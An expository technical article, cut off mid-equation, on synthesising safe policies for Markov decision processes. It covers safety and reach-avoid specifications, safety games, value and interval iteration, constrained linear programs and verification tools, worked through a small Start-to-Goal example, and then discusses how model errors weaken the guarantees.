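# Computing safe policies for Markov decision processes: guarantees, computational limits and reinforcement learning

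## Markov decision processes, policies and safety requirements

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance. It consists of states (the possible situations), actions that an agent can choose, and a probability distribution over the next state for each combination of state and action. The agent can be anything that repeatedly acts and observes the result, such as a robot, an autopilot or a job scheduler. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

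Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s to find policies with low costs or high rewards. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that systems behave as required, use MDPs to find a policy that keeps the system safe and a proof that it does. Computing such a policy from a model and a written requirement (a specification) is called synthesis. A policy is safe by construction if its safety follows from how it was computed rather than from later testing. The word "safe" covers several requirements that have quite different properties.

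### States, actions and chance

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the standard definition of a Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states, one of which is the initial state, and a finite set A of actions. Every state has at least one available action. For each state s and each action a available in s, a transition function δ gives a probability distribution δ(s, a) over states, where δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking a in s. Labels such as *goal* and *hazard* mark the states relevant to the specification.

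The Markov assumption is that the distribution over next states depends only on the current state and action, so the modeller must include any relevant history in the state. Richard Bellman did this in a machine-repair problem that accompanies *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957). His machine has k possible sources of failure, and its state records how many items it has produced since anyone last examined each source, so even one machine has many states.

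A much smaller model is enough to show most of what follows. An agent has to get from Start to Goal. It can wait, take a short route through Narrow, or take a long route through Wide.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | wait | Start with probability 1 |
| Start | short route | Narrow with probability 1 |
| Start | long route | Wide with probability 1 |
| Narrow | continue | Goal 0.9, Crash 0.1 |
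| Wide | continue | Goal 0.5, Wide 0.48, Crash 0.02 |
| Goal | stay | Goal with probability 1 |
| Crash | stay | Crash with probability 1 |

Only Start offers a real choice. Narrow settles matters in a single move. Wide may hold the agent for some time, and each further move there carries the same small risk again, so the 0.02 in the table understates the danger of the long route as a whole. (It is still the safer of the two routes, as a short calculation confirms.)

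### Policies, horizon and reward

In general, a policy maps the history of states and actions so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a finite-memory policy also keeps a bounded record, such as a counter. A deterministic policy always picks a single action, while a randomised one may choose among several at random. Other common names for a policy are "strategy", "scheduler" and "adversary". Fixing a policy resolves every choice of action and so reduces the model to a Markov chain, in which every event of interest has a definite probability.

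The example has only one state that offers a choice, with three actions, so it has exactly three memoryless deterministic policies: wait forever, go short and go long. There are far more policies of the general kind. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) argued against searching through all possible sequences of decisions, which he called "virtually impossible" where chance intervenes. He proposed instead a rule that gives the next decision in terms of the current state. The most basic question is how to maximize the probability of reaching a given set of states, and Baier, Hermanns and Katoen note in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that some deterministic memoryless policy achieves this maximum in every finite MDP.

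With a deadline, however, the best action can depend on how many steps are left. The horizon is the number of steps over which the outcome counts, and it may be finite or infinite. Suppose the agent must reach Goal within a fixed number of moves. The short route takes two moves and succeeds with probability 0.9, which extra time does not improve. The long route succeeds with probability 0.5 within two moves, 0.74 within three, 0.855 within four and 0.910 within five. An agent at Start should therefore take the short route if it has four moves left and the long route if it has five. A policy that chooses correctly in both cases needs a step counter, which is a form of memory. In this small model the counter matters only to an agent that has already used up moves by waiting, but Baier and colleagues show that, in general, limits on steps or accumulated cost require finite memory.

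Randomness is useful when two requirements conflict. Suppose the agent must be as fast as possible on average while crashing with probability at most 0.07. The short route exceeds this limit, while the long route is slower but well within it. The best policy chooses between them at random at Start, taking the short route just often enough to bring the overall crash probability to 0.07. No deterministic policy that meets the limit is as fast on average.

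A reward is a number that the modeller assigns to a state or to an action in a state. It can measure speed, energy used, tasks completed or packets lost, and is called a cost when it measures something unwelcome. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward. Over an infinite horizon, this total can grow without limit, so one either discounts later rewards, takes a long-run average, or stops counting when the agent reaches a target.

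Rewards can represent safety requirements to a limited extent. In an example from Bellman's 1954 paper, the owner of a delicate digging machine sends it each day to one of two gold mines, and every dig may wreck it permanently. The best rule compares the mines by the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Wrecking the machine matters in this example only because of the gold it forfeits. Rewards can also account for safety in the example with Start and Goal, by awarding 1 point for reaching Goal and deducting c points for a crash. On every move out of Wide, Goal is 25 times as likely as Crash, so the long route is worth taking if c is below 25. If c is above 25, the best policy is to wait at Start forever. Someone has to choose c, which controls the risk only indirectly, whereas a formal specification states the tolerated risk explicitly.

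### Safety, liveness and reach-avoid

The usual definitions go back to *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which concerns concurrent programs and does not consider probabilities. It treats a property as a set of runs, which are infinite sequences of states.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. "Never enter Crash" is a safety property because once a run enters Crash, as the run Start, Narrow, Crash does after two moves, nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. "Eventually reach Goal" is a liveness property even though Crash has no way out in the example, because the definition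 covers all sequences of states, including those the model does not permit.

Safety and liveness properties need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, it is enough to find an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, rules out every bad state and remains true after every step. A liveness proof must show that progress cannot stall forever, typically using a quantity that keeps decreasing but has a lower bound.

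Alpern and Schneider also observed that a safety property can never require that something eventually happens. An agent that waits at Start forever satisfies "never enter Crash", but it is useless because it never reaches Goal. A deadline would rule this agent out. "Reach Goal within ten moves" is formally a safety property, since nothing can repair the violation once the tenth move has passed without success. Without a deadline, a requirement to make progress is not a safety property and has to be added separately.

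The most common way to add it is with a reach-avoid property, which requires reaching Goal without first entering Crash. Alpern and Schneider called this form "until" and split it into a safety property (no Crash before Goal) and a liveness property (Goal eventually). They proved that every property can be split this way. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, has an operator for each of these forms. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) use G ("always") for safety, F ("eventually") for reachability and U for "until". In this notation, the example's reach-avoid property is ¬Crash U Goal.

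### "Never" and "with probability at most p"

In a model with chance, a policy satisfies "never enter Crash" if no sequence of possible transitions under that policy leads to Crash. This depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, not on how likely they are. In the example, the only acceptable policy is to wait, because both routes can end in a crash, although one seldom does. In any model where a component may fail at any moment, a requirement of "never" likewise rules out every useful policy.

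Engineers therefore often require that the probability of a crash be at most p. In safety-critical industries, the modeller may not have to choose p. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, point to safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie technical standards that regulators and industries recommend or mandate. The requirement should also state the time horizon. A machine that fails with probability 0.001 at each step has a probability of about 0.63 of failing within a thousand steps, and a probability of 1 of failing eventually if it runs forever. For a system that never stops, a limit on the probability of ever failing is unattainable unless the risk per step falls towards zero, so the sensible requirement is a limit per hour or per mission.

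The requirement "a crash occurs with probability at most p" concerns all possible runs and their probabilities, so neither one crash nor a hundred runs without a crash can settle whether it holds. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) defines safety for such requirements on Markov chains, which is what an MDP becomes once it has a policy. Under this definition, a requirement is a safety property if every violation can be detected at some finite depth of the tree of possible runs. "At most p" is a safety property because, if the true crash probability exceeds p, the probability of a crash within some finite number of steps also exceeds p. "Less than p" is not, because the crash probability may approach exactly p in the limit without reaching it at any finite depth.

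More surprisingly, they treat the reach-avoid requirement "reach Goal without Crash, with probability at least 0.95" as neither a safety nor a liveness property. Two of the policies at Start show why. After two moves, the short route has reached Crash with probability 0.1, so no continuation can satisfy the requirement. It is therefore not a liveness property, which must remain satisfiable after any finite number of moves. Waiting forever also violates the requirement, but the agent could still set out and satisfy it after any finite wait. The requirement is therefore not a safety property either, because every violation of a safety property becomes final after finitely many moves.

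This mixed form is nonetheless the one most used in the field. Its appeal is that a single number both limits the danger and enforces progress. If the agent reaches Goal without Crash with probability at least 0.95, the probability of crashing on the way is at most 0.05. The drawback is that it counts a crash and a failure to arrive as equally bad. A policy that crashes one time in ten and a policy that idles harmlessly one time in ten both score 0.9 if they otherwise succeed. Where that difference matters, the specification needs a separate upper bound on the probability of crashing, combined with either a lower bound on the probability of success or a reward to maximise within the crash bound.

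*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) introduces a language for richer specifications, in which one probability limit can be nested inside another, and a method for computing policies that satisfy them. For example, a nested specification can require that the agent stay, with high probability, among states from which the risk of a later crash is low. This constrains the states the agent visits as well as the overall probability of a crash.

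Any of these requirements can be used for verification or synthesis. Verification means checking whether every policy meets the requirement, while synthesis means finding one that does. In the example, "reach Goal with probability at least 0.8" fails verification because the agent might wait forever. Synthesis is easy, since taking the short route reaches Goal with probability 0.9.

### Where the subject comes from

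Markov decision processes (MDPs) and the first methods for solving them come from Bellman's dynamic programming. Its principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. The aim of computing a correct system from its specification comes from logic. In 1957, the year of Bellman's paper on Markovian decision processes, Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem at a summer institute at Cornell: given a requirement on a circuit, find a circuit that satisfies it or, in the words that Thomas (2007) quotes in *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games*, "determine that there is no such circuit". Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game between the system and its environment, but their solution took so much computation that practical tools remained out of reach for decades, as Finkbeiner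 recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. Control engineers arrived at a related problem in the 1980s. In Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, which *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) summarises, an automaton called a supervisor disables controllable events so that the system obeys its requirements. Probabilistic model checking, which automatically checks probabilistic models against temporal logic specifications, began in the same decade as a way to verify randomised algorithms. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how the field later turned from checking finished systems to synthesising policies, for which MDPs were already the natural model.

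Church's wording carries over to MDPs almost unchanged. Given a model and a requirement such as "reach Goal without Crash, with probability at least 0.95", a method should return a policy with a proof that it meets the requirement, or show that no policy does. This can be done by hand for a model with a seven-row table. Real systems are larger, and nobody knows their probabilities exactly. Tumova and colleagues list both the growing amount of computation and imperfect models among the obstacles to using synthesis on actual robots. These obstacles raise the question of when a safe policy can be computed with a proof, and how much computation that requires.

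## How a safe policy is computed from a known finite model

When a model is finite and all its probabilities are known, standard algorithms can find a safe policy or show that none exists. The algorithm depends on the requirement. The strictest requirement, that a crash never happens, also takes the least computation.

### Absolute safety as a game

Whether a policy can ever enter a bad state depends on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so the usual method replaces chance with an opponent. The agent picks an action, and the opponent then picks any next state that has nonzero probability under that action. The agent wins this safety game if play never enters a bad state.

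The algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state.
2. Strike out every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the example with Start and Goal, the algorithm first marks Crash. It then strikes out the only action in Narrow and the only action in Wide, so it marks both states. Next, it strikes out the short and long routes at Start. Start stays unmarked because waiting remains, and Goal also stays unmarked.

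The unmarked states are exactly those from which a safe policy exists. Each has at least one action that leads only to unmarked states, so the agent can stay among them forever. From a marked state, every action has a possible next state that the algorithm marked earlier, so an unlucky sequence of transitions can reach a bad state whatever the agent does. If the model has n states and every nonzero transition probability is at least q, any policy that starts from a marked state reaches a bad state with probability at least qⁿ. The algorithm therefore excludes no policy whose probability of reaching a bad state is zero, even though it treats every possible transition as one that an opponent could choose.

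The running time is proportional to the number of transitions in the written-out model, because the algorithm examines each transition at most once. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) describes how to achieve this with counters. Here, each state has a counter for its remaining actions. When the algorithm marks a state, it goes through the transitions leading into it, removes the actions they belong to, and lowers the counter of the state that offers each removed action. When a state's counter reaches zero, the algorithm marks that state too.

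The result is a list of permitted actions for each unmarked state, which is more useful than a single policy. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) points out that any strategy that stays within the winning states is winning, so a policy may choose among the permitted actions in any way, with or without memory or randomness. A safe policy never takes an action outside the lists, because that action could lead to a marked state. The lists therefore describe the most permissive safe strategy, and another component can choose among the permitted actions, even while the system is running.

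In the example, an agent that has to reach Goal must accept some risk, and the question becomes how much.

### The smallest crash probability and the largest chance of success

Let y(s) be the smallest crash probability that any policy can achieve from state s. Then y(Crash) = 1, y(Goal) = 0, and Bellman's principle of optimality gives an equation for every other state:

y(s) = minimum over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · y(s′), summed over the next states s′.

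Let x(s) be the largest probability, from state s, of reaching Goal without first entering Crash. It satisfies the same kind of equation, with a maximum in place of the minimum and with x(Goal) = 1 and x(Crash) = 0. A run that enters Crash has failed, whatever it does later, so setting x(Crash) to 0 accounts for the "avoid" half of the requirement and leaves an ordinary problem of reaching a target.

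Wide has only one action, so its equations are easy to solve by hand. The crash probability satisfies y = 0.02 + 0.48y, so y = 1/26, or about 0.0385. The probability of success is 25/26, or about 0.9615. The long route is therefore safer than the short one, which crashes with probability 0.1.

The values for Start are harder to find because waiting leads back to Start. Its equation for success is x(Start) = max(x(Start), 0.9, 25/26). Every number from 25/26 to 1 solves this equation, but the true value is always the smallest solution, here 25/26. Likewise, every number from 0 to 1/26 solves the equation for y(Start), and the true value is 0, which the agent achieves by waiting forever.

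Tools therefore analyse the graph of possible transitions before they compute any probabilities. Baier and colleagues describe polynomial-time graph algorithms that find the states where the maximum probability of reaching a target is exactly 0 or 1. The states where the smallest crash probability is 0 are the unmarked states of the safety game, so the algorithm for absolute safety can find them as a first step. Three methods can compute the remaining values.

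Value iteration starts with 1 for Goal and 0 for every other state. In each round it replaces every state's number with the value of the right-hand side of its equation, computed from the previous round's numbers. After k rounds, a state's number is the highest probability of reaching Goal from that state within k moves.

| Round | Narrow | Wide | Start | Best action at Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
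| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 | short route |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8552 | 0.9 | short route |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9105 | 0.9 | short route |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9370 | 0.9105 | long route |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 | long route |

The change of action in the fifth round matches the deadline example. The crash probability from Wide develops in the same way, with iterates 0.02, 0.0296 and 0.0342, and each further round removes 52% of the remaining distance to 1/26.

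Policy iteration starts with a complete policy and solves a system of linear equations to find its exact value in every state. It then switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats both steps until no switch helps. If the initial policy takes the short route, its value is 0.9 at Start and 25/26 at Wide, so the method switches to the long route, after which no further switch helps. Policy iteration always terminates, because every switch improves the policy and there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies.

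The method must switch actions only when the new one is strictly better. Once Start is worth 25/26, waiting also appears to be worth 25/26, because it leads back to a state with that value, but an agent that always waits never reaches Goal. The same problem arises when reading a policy off a finished table of values, so among tied actions the policy must use one that makes progress toward Goal.

Linear programming finds all the values at once. In a linear program, a solver minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give the version for reaching a target. It minimises the sum of all x(s), with x(s) = 1 for target states and x(s) = 0 for states that cannot reach a target. For every other state and each of its actions, it requires

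x(s) ≥ Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′).

In the example, the constraints include x(Wide) ≥ 0.5 + 0.48 · x(Wide) and x(Start) ≥ x(Wide), and minimising gives 25/26 for both states. Waiting adds only the constraint x(Start) ≥ x(Start), which is always true. The ambiguity at Start does not affect the result, because minimising selects the smallest solution.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that tools mostly use value iteration because it is fast and handles larger models. On a model with 22,469 states, Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for value iteration and 0.24 seconds for policy iteration. Linear programming is attractive because it allows further constraints, which are needed for a second objective.

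### The best reward within a safety limit

A safe policy usually has to serve another objective too, such as arriving quickly or using little energy. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the general problem as maximising expected reward while satisfying the safety property with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0, the problem splits into two easy steps. The first solves the safety game to remove the forbidden actions, and the second uses any standard method to maximise expected reward in the remaining model.

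If ε is greater than 0, this separation no longer works. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a model in which two states each offer two actions and the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.3. Taking the riskier action in both states gives a probability of 0.36, while the other three combinations stay within the limit. Each riskier action is acceptable only if the agent avoids the other, so no list of permitted actions for each state can allow all three safe combinations and exclude the unsafe one.

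One could list the forbidden combinations instead, but Junges and colleagues prove that the list may grow exponentially with the number of states. Their proof uses a chain of n states leading to a bad state. In each state of the chain, a careful action makes the agent half as likely to move on along the chain as a careless action does. For a suitable limit, the agent must take fewer than n/2 careless actions, but can take them anywhere in the chain. Careless actions in any n/2 states therefore form a separate forbidden combination, and there are at least 2^(n/2) such combinations.

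The limit on risk thus applies to the total over the whole run, and a different linear program can enforce it. Each unknown f(s, a) is a frequency, the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s before the run ends. The expected number of departures from a state must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the start of the run as one arrival at the initial state. The crash probability and the expected duration are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a solver can minimise the expected duration while keeping the crash probability within its limit.

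Suppose the agent should finish in as few moves as possible on average, whether in Goal or in Crash, with a crash probability of at most 0.05. The linear program is then:

- Start: f(short) + f(long) = 1. (Each wait is both a departure and an arrival, so waits cancel out.)
- Narrow: f(Narrow) = f(short).
- Wide: f(Wide) = f(long) + 0.48 · f(Wide).
- Crash limit: 0.1 · f(Narrow) + 0.02 · f(Wide) ≤ 0.05.
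- Minimise: f(wait) + f(short) + f(long) + f(Narrow) + f(Wide).

The solution has f(short) = 3/16, f(long) = 13/16, f(Narrow) = 3/16, f(Wide) = 25/16 and no waiting. Dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the policy, which takes the short route with probability 3/16 and the long route otherwise. This policy needs 2.75 moves on average and meets the crash limit exactly. As with the earlier limit of 0.07, no deterministic policy does as well. Always taking the long route needs about 2.92 moves.

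The limit of 0.05 holds only before the agent makes its random choice. In 3 runs out of 16 the agent reaches Narrow, where the crash probability is 0.1. This may be acceptable for a large fleet, where only the overall accident rate matters, but perhaps not for someone aboard a vehicle that has just drawn the short route. A nested specification can rule out such a policy.

### Requirements that depend on the past

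Many requirements concern the order of events. An example is "whenever a warning appears, the brakes are on at the next step", written G(a → X b) in temporal logic, where a stands for the warning, b for braking, G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The model's current state may not show whether a warning appeared one step earlier. The standard solution is to add just enough memory to the model and then apply the methods for reaching or avoiding states.

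The memory is a finite automaton, a machine that reads the labels of the visited states one by one and changes its own state accordingly. Goodall and colleagues explain that every formula in the safety fragment of linear temporal logic has a deterministic automaton that detects every violation as soon as it is final. The automaton for the braking rule has three states. In q0 nothing is pending, in q1 a warning has just appeared, and in q2, which the automaton never leaves, the agent has broken the rule.

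The next step is to combine the model and the automaton into a product that runs them side by side. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the system's current state and q is the automaton's current state, which serves as its memory. The available actions and their probabilities come from the original model. When the system moves to s′, the automaton reads the labels of s′ and updates its own state. Goodall and colleagues give an example in which the automaton is in q1 and an action leads to a state labelled b with probability 0.7 and to a state labelled only a with probability 0.3. In the product, the same action leads to q0 with probability 0.7 and to q2 with probability 0.3.

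The probability of satisfying the formula is then 1 minus the probability of ever reaching q2. Some memoryless policy is optimal in the product. In the original model, this becomes a finite-memory policy that runs the automaton alongside the system and chooses each action based on the current states of both. The step counter in the deadline example is an automaton of this kind. The product can have as many states as the number of model states times the number of automaton states, and the automaton can be far larger than the formula.

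Some liveness requirements can't be definitively met or violated in finitely many steps. An example is a patrol task that Tumova and colleagues write as GF *kitchen*, in which a robot must visit the kitchen again and again. The automaton for such a formula accepts or rejects a run according to which automaton states recur forever. In the product, an end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever while returning to every state in the set. Under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1. Graph algorithms find the end components in which the agent can satisfy the formula, and the remaining task is to maximise the probability of reaching one of them.

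The product construction cannot handle a probability limit nested inside another, because whether a state carries a low risk of a later crash depends on the policy and cannot be determined by an automaton that reads only labels. In the example, suppose that, with probability at least 0.95, the agent must always stay in states from which the crash probability is at most 0.05. The policy that takes the short route with probability 3/16 fails, because it enters either Narrow or Crash with probability 7/32, or about 0.22. Always taking the long route satisfies the requirement, because the agent then leaves the low-risk states only by crashing, which happens with probability 1/26.

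In general, it is an open problem whether any algorithm can find policies for specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the standard language with nested probabilities, when policies may use memory and randomness. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* solves part of this problem for a fragment called Continuing PCTL, which allows nesting but leaves out "or" and "next". The method gives each state lower bounds on the probability of satisfying each part of the formula from there on. When the agent acts, the policy also sets the bounds for every possible next state, and no bound may exceed the average of the bounds that follow it. The paper proves that if these conditions hold everywhere, the policy satisfies every bound.

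The algorithm is a form of value iteration that stores a set of achievable combinations of promises for each state, rather than a single number, because the goals can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, the policy with the lowest overall risk avoids the bad states with probability 3/4 but stays among low-risk states with probability only 1/2, below the required 7/12. Another policy meets this requirement by staying among low-risk states with probability 2/3.

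Every policy that the algorithm returns is correct. It also finds a policy whenever one exists that would satisfy the specification even with slightly stricter probability limits. If no policy exists, the published loop runs forever, so it does not give the negative answer that Church asked for. The experiments are small, with a robot on slippery ground in grids of 7 by 7 and 9 by 10 cells. No earlier algorithm for such specifications was available for comparison.

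### When value iteration may stop

Value iteration approaches the true values but may never reach them, so it needs a stopping rule. Programs usually stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance from one round to the next, but the answer can still be badly wrong.

Suppose each move from Wide led to Crash with probability 10⁻⁷, to Goal with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise back to Wide. Crash and Goal are equally likely, so the probability of eventually crashing is 0.5. The first round of value iteration changes the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program stops there and reports a crash probability of 10⁻⁷. A small change between rounds can mean that the values have almost settled or that they are moving very slowly. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*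 that the error can be arbitrarily large whatever the tolerance.

The iterates approach the true value from below, so the computed probability may be too low. This is cautious when estimating the probability of success, but underestimating the probability of a crash may lead someone to approve a dangerous policy.

Interval iteration, introduced by Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege, fixes this by also computing a sequence of upper bounds. The sequence starts at 1 wherever the true value is still unknown and uses the same equations. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For the crash probability from the original Wide, the upper bounds after the first three rounds are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.1448. After seven rounds the upper bound is 0.0441, which proves that the crash probability is below 0.05. After 19 rounds the two bounds differ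 by less than one in a million.

End components can prevent the upper bounds from falling. At Start, the upper bound on the probability of success begins at 1 and stays there, because waiting leads back to Start and keeps the maximum over the three actions at 1. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) describes the same problem with two states that keep each other's upper bound at 1. The remedy is to merge each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of the component. At Start, this removes the option to wait, which is harmless because waiting never raises the probability of success. The upper bound then falls to 25/26.

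Obtaining this guarantee can take a long time. In the slow version of Wide, interval iteration would need about 69 million rounds to bring the bounds within 10⁻⁶ of each other. Optimistic value iteration, which *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) summarises, tries to avoid some of this work by guessing an upper bound. It runs ordinary value iteration for a while, adds a small margin to the result and checks this guess by applying the equations to it once. If no number increases, the guess is a valid upper bound. For example, 0.05 is a valid upper bound on the crash probability in the original Wide because 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.044, which is less than 0.05.

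Even a correct method can fail when implemented as a program. Rounding can push a bound to the wrong side of the true value. Kohlen and colleagues also report that the published pseudocode of another sound method has an omission, which shows up on only 1 of 78 standard benchmark models, and that an implementation of interval iteration for rewards fails to converge on some inputs. They therefore proved interval iteration for reachability correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and derived executable code from the proof. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and is competitive in speed with unverified tools.

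### What the tools produce

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main model-checking tools for these models. Both are free and open source, and PRISM comes from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford. The user describes the system in a modelling language, and the tool generates the states and transitions. To find the largest probability of eventually reaching a state labelled *goal*, for example, the user enters the query Pmax=? [F "goal"]. The tool returns this probability and, on request, a policy that achieves it.

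Volk and colleagues demonstrate Storm on a children's board game in which the players try to pick sixteen pieces of fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides most moves, and the players choose only when it shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit. The model has 22,469 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. Loosening the precision from Storm's default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 lowered the computed probability to 0.5815.

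*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compared Storm with two other tools, MultiGain and PET. Storm ran value iteration with a guaranteed error bound, MultiGain used linear programming, and PET explored only part of the model. Storm was fastest on every benchmark except one, where PET could ignore almost the whole model.

The user can fix the computed policy and check other properties of the resulting Markov chain. In the board game, the policy that is best for winning collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy optimized for collecting them. Such checks are useful because people seldom specify everything they care about.

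The policy itself is harder to read. Storm stores it as a table with one entry for each state, and a standard conversion of the board-game policy into a decision tree has 15 layers. Volk and colleagues obtained a readable version only after they supplied the right concepts, such as "this tree has the most fruit left", and had another tool search for a policy with a small decision tree. Within a minute, the tool found a policy that amounts to always taking fruit from the fullest tree.

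## What the guarantee covers when the model may be wrong

The proof that the long route crashes with probability 1/26 is a proof about a seven-row table. It applies to an actual vehicle only if the table describes that vehicle correctly, so the guarantee is a conditional statement. The real system meets the requirement if:

- the model contains every behaviour that matters for safety;
- the probabilities in the model are right;
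- the agent observes the current state correctly;
- the specification captures the harm that people want to prevent;
- the software that computes and runs the policy is correct, and the hardware does what the software tells it to.

### How the premises fail

Every model leaves things out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone that must not hit a building. Its model leaves out temperature, which has no bearing on collisions. If the model also left out a second drone in the same airspace, no calculation on the model could prevent a collision with that drone. The modeller can instead include the second drone and assume the worst about it. In one of the paper's experiments, the second drone actively tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however it really flies. This only helps with dangers that the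 modeller has thought of. For other dangers, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, proposes a monitor that checks during operation whether new observations are consistent with the model.

A proof that a crash is impossible still holds when the model's probabilities are wrong, provided that the model has the right set of possible transitions. But wrong probabilities can invalidate a guarantee that the probability of a crash stays below any limit above zero. The main way to address this is to use robust MDPs, which replace exact probabilities with sets of possible ones.

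Even a perfect model does not protect an agent that is mistaken about its current state. If a vision system takes a pedestrian for a shadow, the policy will choose an action suited to an empty road. Könighofer and colleagues recommend including the sensor in the model with a probability of failure, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail leaves no useful policy. If the agent can never see the full state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only observations related to the state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that computing optimal policies for these models over an infinite horizon is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. It may still be possible to compute a cautious policy, such as one restricted to actions that are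 safe in every state the agent could be in.

Even if everything else is correct, the specification can be wrong. For example, a warehouse robot that provably never touches anyone may still park in front of a fire exit. There is no algorithm for finding such omissions, because a computer can compare the policy only with the written specification. Engineers can check a finished policy against further properties, as Volk and colleagues did with their board game. Ammann also wants tools that show human auditors edge cases and hidden assumptions.

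Software errors can undermine the proof, as with the mistakes that Kohlen and colleagues found in published algorithms, and they can also undermine the program that runs the policy. Formal verification of code is the usual remedy, and AI is making it much faster. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code helped to prove key cryptographic properties of the messaging protocol Signal in a four-week project. The system also correctly found that the proof could not be completed for older versions with known flaws. The project covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

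Verifying a machine's software does not rule out failures from other causes. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They ruled out certain failures caused by bugs but not those caused by a defective transistor, and they proved nothing about the physics of landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions.

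### Construction, checking, testing and penalties

An engineer can take a policy from elsewhere, instead of synthesising one, and compute its crash probability in the model. This check gives as strong a guarantee as synthesis, under the same assumptions. If the policy fails the check, the engineer has to find another without knowing whether a safe one exists.

Testing means running the finished policy and counting the crashes. Testing on the real system requires no model, so it can expose errors in the model, such as a missing behaviour or a wrong probability, that no proof would reveal. But it supports only a statistical conclusion about conditions like those of the test. A proof covers every run in the model, including rare runs that a tester would probably never see. It therefore makes sense to use both.

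Penalising crashes in the reward is weaker than any of these. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the agent may take harmful actions while exploring and is not guaranteed to avoid them afterwards. Even an optimal policy can still break a safety limit. With the earlier reward of 1 point for reaching Goal and a penalty of 20 for a crash, the best policy takes the long route. Its crash probability of 1/26 would exceed a limit of 0.03, and we could not see this from the reward calculation.

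### The effect of one wrong number

Suppose that Wide really leads to Crash with probability 0.04 instead of 0.02, and back to Wide with probability 0.46 instead of 0.48. The probability of reaching Goal on each move remains 0.5. The crash probability now satisfies y = 0.04 + 0.46y, so y = 0.04/0.54, or about 0.074. A policy that always takes the long route therefore meets a limit of 0.05 in the original model but exceeds it in reality. The short route also exceeds the limit, with a crash probability of 0.1.

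The error in the table was 0.02, but the crash probability rose by almost 0.036, because the agent makes nearly two moves in Wide on average and faces the extra risk on each one. The increase is larger when the agent stays longer. In the slow version of Wide, where each move leads to Crash or Goal with probability 10⁻⁷ each, doubling the probability of Crash per move raises the total crash probability from 0.5 to 0.667. An observer would have to watch tens of millions of moves to have much chance of noticing the difference.

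### Planning for the worst case

A robust MDP replaces each probability distribution δ(s, a) with a set P(s, a) of distributions that might be the true one. As in the safety game, the agent plays against an opponent, here called nature, which responds to each action by choosing the distribution from the set that is worst for the agent. Value iteration needs only one change. For the probability of reaching Goal without a crash, the equation becomes

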